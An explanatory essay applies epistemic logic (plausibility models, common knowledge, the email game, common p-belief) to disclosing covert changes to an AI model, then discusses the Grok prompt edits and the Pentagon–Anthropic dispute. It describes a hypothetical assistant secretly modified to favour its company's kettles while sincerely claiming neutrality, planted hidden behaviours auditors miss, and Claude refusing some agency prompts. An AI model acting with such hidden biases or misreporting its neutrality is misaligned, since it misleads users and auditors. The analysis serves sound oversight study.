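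Events have rankings too. Write x < y if a party finds y more plausible than x. Worlds after the event are pairs, as before, and a party compares two pairs only if it could tell apart neither the old worlds nor the events. The action-priority rule for comparing them is:

(w, e) < (v, f) if and only if either e < f, or e and f are equally plausible and w < v.

The rule therefore applies the ranking of events first and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties, which gives new information priority over old beliefs.

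Baltag and Smets leave out events that change facts, but say that their approach could easily include them. Van Eijck's definitions cover such events, so we use them to model the modification. We work out the application to our three parties here.

On Friday there is one world, w. Over the weekend, either the agent's goals change (e) or nothing happens (n). Only the developer can tell which event took place. The agent and the auditor both find n more plausible, which we write as e < n. Product update gives two worlds, (w, e) and (w, n), and the action-priority rule makes (w, e) < (w, n) for the agent and the auditor. The actual world is (w, e), but both believe that nothing has happened, because that is true at (w, n), the world they find more plausible.

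So far, everyone's beliefs are those of pattern 3. The knowledge arrows are those of pattern 2, since neither the agent nor the auditor can exclude (w, e). Now the developer announces c. The world (w, n) disappears, and (w, e) is still there for everyone:

| Time | Worlds the auditor cannot tell apart | Most plausible | What the auditor believes | What it knows about c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | w | w | ¬c, correctly | That it is false |
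| Monday | (w, e) and (w, n) | (w, n) | ¬c, wrongly | Nothing |
| After the notice | (w, e) followed by t | The same | c and g, correctly | That it is true |

The agent's column would look the same. After the notice, only one world remains, so c and g are common knowledge among all three parties.

The auditor also gets the date right, which it did not do after event k. It knows that a modification had occurred by Monday, so it has reason to recheck Tuesday's kettle recommendations.

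### When a true notice misleads

In this example, the auditor could think of only one modification. Suppose we add event f from pattern 6, which makes the assistant's answers shorter without changing its goal. The auditor finds n most plausible, then f, then e. The actual event is still e, and the company announces only that it has modified the assistant.

The notice rules out the world where nothing changed. Of the remaining two, the auditor finds the one with shorter answers more plausible, so it now believes that the company shortened the answers and did not change the goal. Before the notice, the auditor correctly believed that the answers were as long as ever. It is now wrong about their length, even though everything the company told it was true.

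Smets illustrates this effect with Professor Albert Winestein, who feels that he is a genius. He knows that he must be a genius or drunk, and believes that he is a sober genius. In fact he is both drunk and a genius. If a blood test showed that he was drunk, he would attribute the feeling to drink and wrongly conclude that he was not a genius.

Such reactions depend on conditional beliefs, which are what a party would believe if it learned a given statement. If c is a plain fact, what the auditor believes after a trusted announcement of c is what it already believed conditional on c. Monday's ranking already contains these conditional beliefs, so a company that knows the ranking can predict that a vague notice will leave the auditor thinking of shorter answers. Including g in the notice as well would rule out both wrong worlds at once.

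### How much to trust the company

Deleting the worlds where c is false means treating the company as infallible, which is generous to a company that has just admitted hiding something. Smets distinguishes three attitudes to a source:

- If the source is infallible, the party deletes every world where the statement is false.
- If the source is fallible but the party strongly trusts it, the party moves all worlds where the statement is true above all others. This is a radical upgrade.
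- If the party barely trusts the source, it moves only the most plausible of those worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. This is a conservative upgrade.

After either kind of upgrade, the auditor believes that the company shortened the answers, just as it did when it took the company to be infallible. The two upgrades lead to different beliefs once the auditor measures the answers and finds that they are no shorter, which rules out the world with f. After a radical upgrade, the next most plausible world is the one with e, so the auditor concludes that the company changed the goal. After a conservative upgrade, the next most plausible world is the one where nothing happened, so the auditor stops believing the notice, even though the measurement did not contradict it.

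The action-priority rule can represent a trusted but fallible notice with two events, a truthful notice with precondition c and a false notice in the same words with precondition ¬c. The auditor cannot tell them apart but finds the truthful one more plausible. In the version with only e and n, this leaves two worlds, one where the company modified the assistant and truthfully said so, and one where it did nothing but said it had modified the assistant. On Monday the auditor found it more plausible that nothing had happened. But the rule puts the ranking of the notices ahead of that earlier ranking, so the auditor now believes c.

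If the agent has the same ranking, all three parties have common belief in c. They don't have common knowledge of c, because the agent and the auditor have not ruled out that the confession is false.

This weaker result has an advantage if the company later says that the notice was a mistake and concerned another product, because a party that has only changed its ranking can change it back. Van Eijck points out that if everyone instead takes both statements as infallible, a public announcement of p followed by one of ¬p leaves everyone's knowledge inconsistent.

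The assistant may not revise its beliefs in this way. Baltag and Smets mention that their update cannot deal with forgetful agents, because it has perfect recall built in. Fine-tuning does not necessarily preserve perfect recall. New information also does not always take priority in real models. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false claims and then truthfully told them about the training, but the models kept most of their belief in the claims.

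### "We may have modified the assistant"

A cautious company might say only that it may have modified the assistant. Action-priority update cannot then make an auditor who believed ¬c stop believing it and wait for more information, though one would expect that reaction. Belardinelli and Zhang prove this, at least for models like ours, where the party considers two worlds and finds one strictly more plausible.

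An announcement that changes no facts cannot make the auditor suspend judgment about c, because of the rule for comparing pairs. To suspend judgment, the auditor needs a most plausible world where c is true and an equally plausible one where c is false. Here these would come from w1 and w0 respectively. Two pairs are equally plausible only if their events are equally plausible and their old worlds were too. Since the auditor found w0 strictly more plausible than w1, an event can keep or reverse this order but cannot produce a tie.

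Belardinelli and Zhang also object that a party in a plausibility model is never wrong about its own beliefs. They describe an employer who says he believes in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. On one reading, he believes candidates of that gender are better qualified but falsely believes that he doesn't hold this view. An assistant that recommends the company's kettles and sincerely calls itself neutral may be similar.

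Their alternative uses ordinary arrows without a ranking. If someone publicly says that φ might be false, every party that believes φ gains arrows to all the worlds where φ is false, and everyone else's arrows stay the same. Belardinelli and Zhang call this a hedged public announcement, and they extend the logic to private announcements.

We can apply this to pattern 3, where the agent and the auditor believe that nothing has changed. When the company warns that this might be false, both get arrows to w1 and now have exactly the arrows of pattern 2. If the company then announces c, the notice removes w0 and leaves everyone with a loop at w1, so c becomes common knowledge. Without the warning, the same notice made the agent and the auditor believe everything.

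The warning has the odd side effect of giving the developer a new arrow at w0, because the developer also believed there that nothing had changed. Between the warning and the notice, the agent and the auditor therefore think that the developer may be unsure whether anything changed.

When f is a third possibility, the warning gives the auditor arrows to both kinds of modification, and the notice removes only the world where nothing happened. The auditor then knows that the company modified the assistant but not how, as in pattern 6. It doesn't conclude that the answers got shorter, because it has no ranking that favors this possibility.

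### Who knows the model?

We work out what the agent believes about the auditor by starting from the worlds the agent considers possible and following the auditor's arrows from there. Schlögl and colleagues report an argument by the logician Sergei Artemov that the agent could do this itself only if the model is common knowledge among the parties. That common knowledge would have to include worlds that a party does not consider possible and uses only to work out what others believe.

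*Endogenizing Epistemic Actions* (Nalls and Bjorndahl, 2017) makes a similar point about event models. In its example, Anne and Bob want to know whether a policy passed at a board meeting. Carl tells them in French, which Bob speaks and Anne does not. The obvious event model has two events, one for each answer, which Bob can tell apart and Anne cannot. After the update, Anne knows that Bob has learned the answer, and Bob knows that Anne hasn't, even though nobody had assumed that either knew which languages the other speaks.

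The modeller can correct this by adding a fact, "Bob speaks French", and a third event in which Carl speaks and nobody understands him. If Anne also speaks French, the third event no longer works, because she always understands Carl, and the modeller has to split it in two. Nalls and Bjorndahl object that the modeller must work out the desired uncertainty first and then build it into the events. In their own logic, what a party can tell apart depends on the world, so the parties can be uncertain about it just as they can be about any other fact.

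Schlögl and colleagues object that if a plausibility model is common knowledge, so are the parties' rankings, and then no update is truly private. In our example, the auditor has the same ranking at both worlds, so even before the notice it is common knowledge that the auditor believes nothing has happened and that it would accept c if the company announced it. But a real company about to confess may not know how the auditor will react.

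We can answer part of this objection by adding worlds and events where the auditor's ranking is different, as Nalls and Bjorndahl do for Bob's French. The developer then no longer knows the ranking. The objection is harder to answer for the auditor. To revise its beliefs later, the auditor must be unable to exclude the modified world on Monday, and in these models it then knows that it has not excluded that world. The models can therefore represent a modification that the auditor finds extremely implausible, but not one it has never thought of.

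### Separate worlds for each party's beliefs

Schlögl and colleagues solve the privacy problem by giving each party its own copy of the relevant worlds, which they call a cluster. One cluster might contain the auditor's beliefs and another what the auditor thinks the agent believes, so an event can change one without affecting the other.

Their example has three teenage brothers, Balder, Loki and Thor, who are preparing for an exam. It has one question, whether p is true, and the right answer is no. None of them knows this, and their ignorance is common belief. Loki lies to Balder that he has overheard Thor boasting that the answer is p. Balder pretends not to believe him, so Loki thinks that the trick has failed. In fact, Balder now believes that Thor believes p, that Loki believes this about Thor, and that Loki believes p too:

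B_b (B_t p ∧ B_l B_t p ∧ B_l p)

Balder himself still has no opinion about p, because he considers Thor rash and boastful.

With an ordinary private message, Balder would end up believing everything, since he was sure that Thor and Loki did not know the answer. Schlögl and colleagues give a procedure that builds an event model from the formula. The resulting worlds fall into six clusters:

- the actual world by itself, which nobody considers possible
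- Balder's beliefs, with p and ¬p both open
- what Balder thinks Thor believes, with only p
- what Balder thinks Loki believes, with only p
- what Balder thinks Loki believes about Thor's beliefs, with only p
- a copy of the original model, for everything the trick did not affect

Loki's and Thor's arrows from the actual world lead to the copy of the original model, so their beliefs don't change. Balder also believes that Loki thinks Balder has no opinion about the answer. All three have consistent beliefs.

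A similar case can arise in pattern 2, where it is common knowledge that the agent does not know whether c is true. Suppose someone privately convinces the auditor, wrongly, that the agent has come to believe c. An ordinary private message would make the auditor believe every statement. The procedure for B_u B_a c instead gives the auditor one cluster where c is open and another where c is true, which represents what the auditor thinks the agent believes. The agent does not notice anything.

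Schlögl and colleagues prove that their procedure always achieves its goal and leaves unrelated beliefs unchanged. But the goal can only be to give parties additional beliefs, either one or several joined by "and". It cannot be "the auditor no longer believes ¬c", because new ignorance might contradict what the auditor already believes. It also cannot be "the auditor believes c or the auditor believes ¬c", because there is more than one way to achieve that.

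These limits matter for a disclosure because an auditor who suspects nothing has to give up a belief. If we apply the procedure to pattern 3 with the goal B_u c, it keeps only the auditor's worlds where c is true. There are none, so the auditor loses all its arrows and its beliefs become inconsistent, as they did with product update. Clusters let a party change its mind about what others believe, but only if it has not already ruled out the truth about the facts in question.

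### What the auditor believed on Monday

Each approach describes the auditor's state of mind before the disclosure differently:

| Approach | The auditor on Monday | After a truthful, trusted notice of c |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 2 with product update | Has no opinion about c | c is common knowledge |
| Pattern 3 with product update | Believes ¬c and has excluded c | The auditor believes everything |
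| Plausibility model | Believes ¬c and knows that it has not excluded c | c is common knowledge |
| Pattern 3 with a hedged warning first | Believes ¬c and has excluded c | c is common knowledge |
| Pattern 3 with clusters | Believes ¬c and has excluded c | The auditor believes everything |

The difference between the descriptions would matter in an inquiry into why the auditor did not look for a modification. If the plausibility model fits, the auditor considered the possibility and judged it too unlikely to investigate, so investigators can ask whether that judgment was reasonable. In pattern 3, the auditor never considered the possibility, so investigators would have to ask why it was missing from the auditor's list, which may be a question for whoever designed the audit.

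The auditor's behavior on Monday may not show which description is right, because under both it believes that nothing has happened and runs no tests. One could ask it what it would conclude if it learned that the company had modified the assistant. The auditor has a definite answer in a plausibility model, such as "then they probably shortened the answers", but it has none in pattern 3, where the question may also alert it to the possibility of a change.

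## How messages and public records approach common knowledge

On Wednesday's call, everyone heard the company's notice at the same moment. Companies more often send such notices by email, which may not arrive. The auditor can confirm that the email arrived, but then does not know whether the confirmation did. No number of confirmations makes c common knowledge, and the standard illustration is a story about two generals.

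### Two generals and a messenger

In the version that Halpern and Moses analyse, two divisions of an army camp on hills above a valley, with the enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour per trip and may get lost or captured. On this night, he gets through every time.

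General A sends a messenger to General B, proposing to attack at dawn. B receives the message, but A does not know this and so will not attack yet. B therefore sends the messenger back. Now A knows that B has the message, but B does not know that A knows, so A has to confirm that B's reply arrived. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, as in the chain of events with the spam filter.

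To prove that no plan works, suppose that some plan leads both generals to attack after some number of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had not. The generals only attack together, so the other general must also attack without receiving it. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the plan works with one fewer delivery. We can repeat this argument until no messages remain, but then B would have to attack without having heard of the attack.

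### The theorem behind the story

Halpern and Moses prove a general version for any group of two or more. They say that communication is not guaranteed if it is always possible that no further messages will arrive, and if a party that has received nothing for a while must consider it possible that nobody else has either. In such a system, the group has common knowledge of a fact at a given time if and only if it would also have had that knowledge if no message had arrived by then.

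The proof uses the fact that when a group has common knowledge of something, each member knows that the group has it. What a member knows depends only on its own history. So if one member's history is the same in two possible courses of events, the group has common knowledge in both or in neither. Some member did not receive the last message that arrived. That member's history could have been the same without the message, so removing the message doesn't change what is common knowledge. We can remove the remaining messages in the same way.

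Suppose the company modifies the assistant and emails the auditor. If no message had arrived, the auditor would not have known whether anything had happened, so the change would not have been common knowledge. By the theorem, neither the email nor any exchange of confirmations can make it common knowledge.

Some facts become common knowledge without messages. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Similarly, if everyone knew in advance that a retraining would take place on Saturday, the retraining becomes common knowledge when Saturday comes.

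Halpern and Moses also show that common knowledge has to begin for everyone at once. Even an email that is certain to arrive, but at an unknown time, does not create common knowledge when the auditor opens it, because the company observes nothing at that moment.

### Acting on many confirmations

The generals insist on certainty, but most people would act on a good chance of success. Even so, Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that two parties who have exchanged 20 confirmations may still behave quite differently from parties with common knowledge. His two players face one of two coordination problems, and only one player learns which.

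We can adapt the game to the agent and the auditor. After a modification, they should repeat last quarter's fairness check together, which requires the agent to stop serving customers and the auditor to book staff. If there was a modification and both start the check, each gains 1. A party that starts in any other case loses 2, and a party that does not start gets 0. Starting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of gaining 1 is above 2/3.

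The company reliably tells the agent about any modification through its written instructions. The agent's mail program then emails the auditor, the auditor's program automatically confirms receipt, the agent's program confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with a small probability ε.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* begins with a player who has received nothing. An auditor without an email knows that either there was no modification (probability 0.51, using the proof's numbers) or there was one and the email failed to arrive (0.49ε, where ε is the chance that an email is lost). If ε is 0.05, the chance that there was no modification is about 95%, so the auditor does not start.

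If an agent knows about the modification but has received no reply to its email, either the email failed, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply failed, with probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that no reply came, the chance that the email failed is 1/(2 − ε), or about 51%. The auditor does not start if the email failed, and this risk is high enough that the agent should not start either. The same reasoning applies to an auditor who has received one email but no answer to its confirmation, then to an agent with one confirmation, and so on, so neither party starts the check, however many messages get through.

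If c were common knowledge, both parties could sensibly start the check. In the email game, the parties may have a hundred levels of "everyone knows" and still do nothing. But the argument for doing nothing takes about as many steps of reasoning as there are messages, so real people may stop reasoning earlier and go ahead with the check.

### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced certainty with a probability p. A fact is common p-belief in a group if every member believes it with probability at least p, every member believes with probability at least p that they all believe it this strongly, and so on without end.

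Common p-belief can also be established without checking every item on this endless list. A condition F is p-evident if, whenever F is true, every member of the group gives F a probability of at least p. Then c is common p-belief if some p-evident F is true and, whenever F is true, every member gives c a probability of at least p. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

Suppose that the company sends one notice to the agent and another to the auditor after every modification, and never at any other time. Each notice arrives with probability 0.95, independently of the other, and nobody confirms anything. The parties have common knowledge of these arrangements. We calculated the following probabilities for this example:

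| Notices that arrive | Probability after a modification | Agent's probability that both arrived | Auditor's | Developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9025 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Only the agent's | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| Only the auditor's | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Neither | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.9025 |

This weekend both notices arrive. F is the condition that both arrived. The agent and the auditor each have their own notice, so each knows c and gives F a probability of 0.95. F is therefore 0.95-evident for the two of them, and c is common 0.95-belief. E c is true between them because both know c, but E² c is false because neither knows that the other was told.

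The figure is lower when the group includes the developer, who knows c but can't see whether either notice arrives. The developer is 95% sure that the agent has been told and 95% sure that the auditor has, but only 90.25% sure that both have. So c is common 0.9025-belief among the three.

Neither figure can be higher unless a modification was almost certain beforehand, because a higher figure would require F to cover cases where only one notice arrived. In those cases, the party that received no notice normally thinks that nothing happened.

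### Two notices do better than a hundred confirmations

In the email game, c never becomes common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. At every stage, a party waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely than not that its last message failed to arrive. If we trace these beliefs back one message at a time, we always reach an auditor who has heard nothing and doubts c. A long exchange can therefore produce many levels of knowledge without coming close to common knowledge in Monderer and Samet's sense. Two unconfirmed notices come fairly close, even though they produce only one level.

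Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and each party expects the other to start the fairness check if it receives a notice. A party with a notice then expects to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, so it should start the check too. Starting the check is worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of notices fail. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion about a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. Success is possible but not guaranteed, because a party that expects the other to ignore its notice should ignore its own. A company that wants the agent and the auditor to act together should still notify each directly rather than rely on one to tell the other.

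Common 0.95-belief after two notices requires that the company never send false notices, but not that it report every change. If it always sends notices in pairs, an auditor who receives one still knows c and is still 95% sure that the agent received the other. Selective reporting does affect what the auditor can infer from receiving no notice. Suppose the chance of a modification is 10%. After a weekend without a notice, the chance that there was a modification is about 0.6% if the company always sends notices, and about 5.5% if it sends them for only half of its modifications. None of this applies to an auditor who had given c a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule doesn't define what that auditor should believe after receiving a notice.

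### One record for everybody

A company can post one notice where everyone can read it instead of sending separate notices. Halpern and Moses, drawing on Clark and Marshall, mention two ways people get common knowledge. They can witness something together, as the muddy children do when they hear their father, or they can belong to a community whose members all know it, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. A public record substitutes for being in the same room, but people read it at different times.

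A deadline can solve this problem. Suppose the company posts a dated entry about the modification at noon on Saturday, and all three parties are certain to read it by noon on Sunday. They share a clock, and these rules are common knowledge. On Saturday afternoon the auditor may not know whether the agent has read the entry, so c need not be common knowledge. At noon on Sunday c is common knowledge, because each party knows that the others have read the entry, that the others know this too, and so on. The theorem about messages does not apply, because everyone is certain to read the entry.

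Without a deadline, the parties can reach only weaker states, such as one that Halpern and Moses associate with actions everyone takes eventually but not at the same time. Halpern and Moses also consider it safe to treat a fact as common knowledge when strictly it is not, roughly if nothing the parties will ever encounter contradicts the assumption. If readers sometimes forget to check, common p-belief is the better description.

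The type of record also affects what readers can learn. A system prompt gives a chatbot written instructions before the user's messages. Release notes are the developer's own description of an update. To sign a model version, a developer computes a fingerprint of the weights file and attaches a digital signature to that fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does. In an append-only log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the earlier ones, so rewriting an old entry leaves a mismatch.

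| Record | What readers can learn | What they still cannot tell | Does the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | The wording of the instructions and, with a history, when it changed | Whether the running prompt is the same, or whether the weights changed | It reads the current prompt but usually not earlier ones |
| Release notes | The changes the developer chose to describe | What the developer left out | Only if someone supplies them |
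| Signed model version | Whether a given file is the one the developer signed | What the weights make the model do | Only if it can inspect its own file |
| Append-only log | Which changes the developer entered, and in what order | Changes that nobody entered | Only if it can look the log up |

If versions of the file are signed, a new fingerprint can show that the file has changed (c), but not whether the assistant now favours the company's kettles (g). An auditor who sees only the assistant's answers also has to trust somebody else about which file produces them.

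A log is good evidence about dates. If the company enters a modification on Saturday, it cannot later claim to have made it on Wednesday, as long as readers kept the fingerprints and compare them. If they don't compare them, the company could show the auditor one log and its customers another. None of these records rules out an unrecorded change, so an honest developer that changed nothing over the weekend still cannot prove it.

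The agent often does not read the public record. An assistant that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones has to receive the record every time. Halpern and Moses compare membership of a community to information inserted into a processor before it joins a network, and a system prompt can supply such information to an assistant. The company that writes the prompt could include the latest log entries, but the assistant cannot tell whether they are complete unless it can read the public log itself. Common knowledge also requires the auditor to know that the assistant reads the log.

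### The unauthorised change to Grok

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" on the social network X without being asked. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone modified the prompt of the bot that answers people on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and violated the company's policies.

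xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit got around it. The company promised further checks and a team to watch for problems around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. At the time, xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies with public system prompts among those checked for *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

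In a similar incident in February, Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that a rogue employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change once users began pointing it out.

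All seven patterns assume that the developer knows c. On xAI's account, only the person who edited the prompt knew it at first, so to model these incidents we need to split d into that editor and the rest of the company. The editor has a loop at e. Before anyone noticed Grok's strange answers, the rest of the company had an arrow from e to n, just like an unsuspecting auditor. If an auditor had asked xAI's managers then whether anyone had changed the prompt, the managers could sincerely have said no. An auditor should therefore ask both whether the company made a change and who in the company could have made one unseen.

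Grok received the new instruction in its prompt, so it had access to the content of the change. But the prompt may not have shown that the instruction was new or that nobody had approved it.

Publishing prompts helps outsiders detect such an edit only if the public copy always matches the one in use. If an employee can change the running prompt without updating the copy on GitHub, everyone who reads that copy, including the employee's managers, will wrongly believe the prompt is unchanged. Even a matching copy does not ensure that the instructions are good. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI later reversed other prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses.

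### The Pentagon and Claude

A legal question arose in 2026 over what a customer can know about a model that another company trained. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US Department of War (the Pentagon) from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. An internal Pentagon memorandum warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might alter or disable it during military operations.

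The Pentagon can largely rule out changes after delivery. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Deployed models do not change on their own, and updating one means replacing the whole model. The Pentagon can also compare file fingerprints to check that the model it runs is the one it tested.

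Fingerprints cannot show what Anthropic trained into the model before delivery. To find that out, the Pentagon has to rely on tests that it and outside cloud providers run on each new model without Anthropic's supervision. The court pointed out that the government had not discussed in its record why such tests would fail to find hidden biases. This omission weakened the government's case, although investigators in experiments often missed planted behaviours. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its doubt about hidden training applies to every supplier.

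A customer may also learn of a restriction only when the model refuses a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to solve the problem. The court found nothing to suggest that the agency thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously.

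The courts disagreed about the designations. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system or maliciously introduce unwanted functions. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation 2–1. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude might be unreliable in military operations, because of its built-in limits and the unresolved contract dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national-security risk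 covered by the law.

The majority did not require bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the majority as looking at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

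Both sides already knew the contract restrictions, having negotiated over them for months, so more disclosure of the kind found in release notes would not have settled the dispute. The majority's reasoning also did not depend on proof that Anthropic had secretly modified anything. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges had suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were sufficient grounds. An event model would represent this distrust as an arrow to a world where the developer has interfered.

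On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The court had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.
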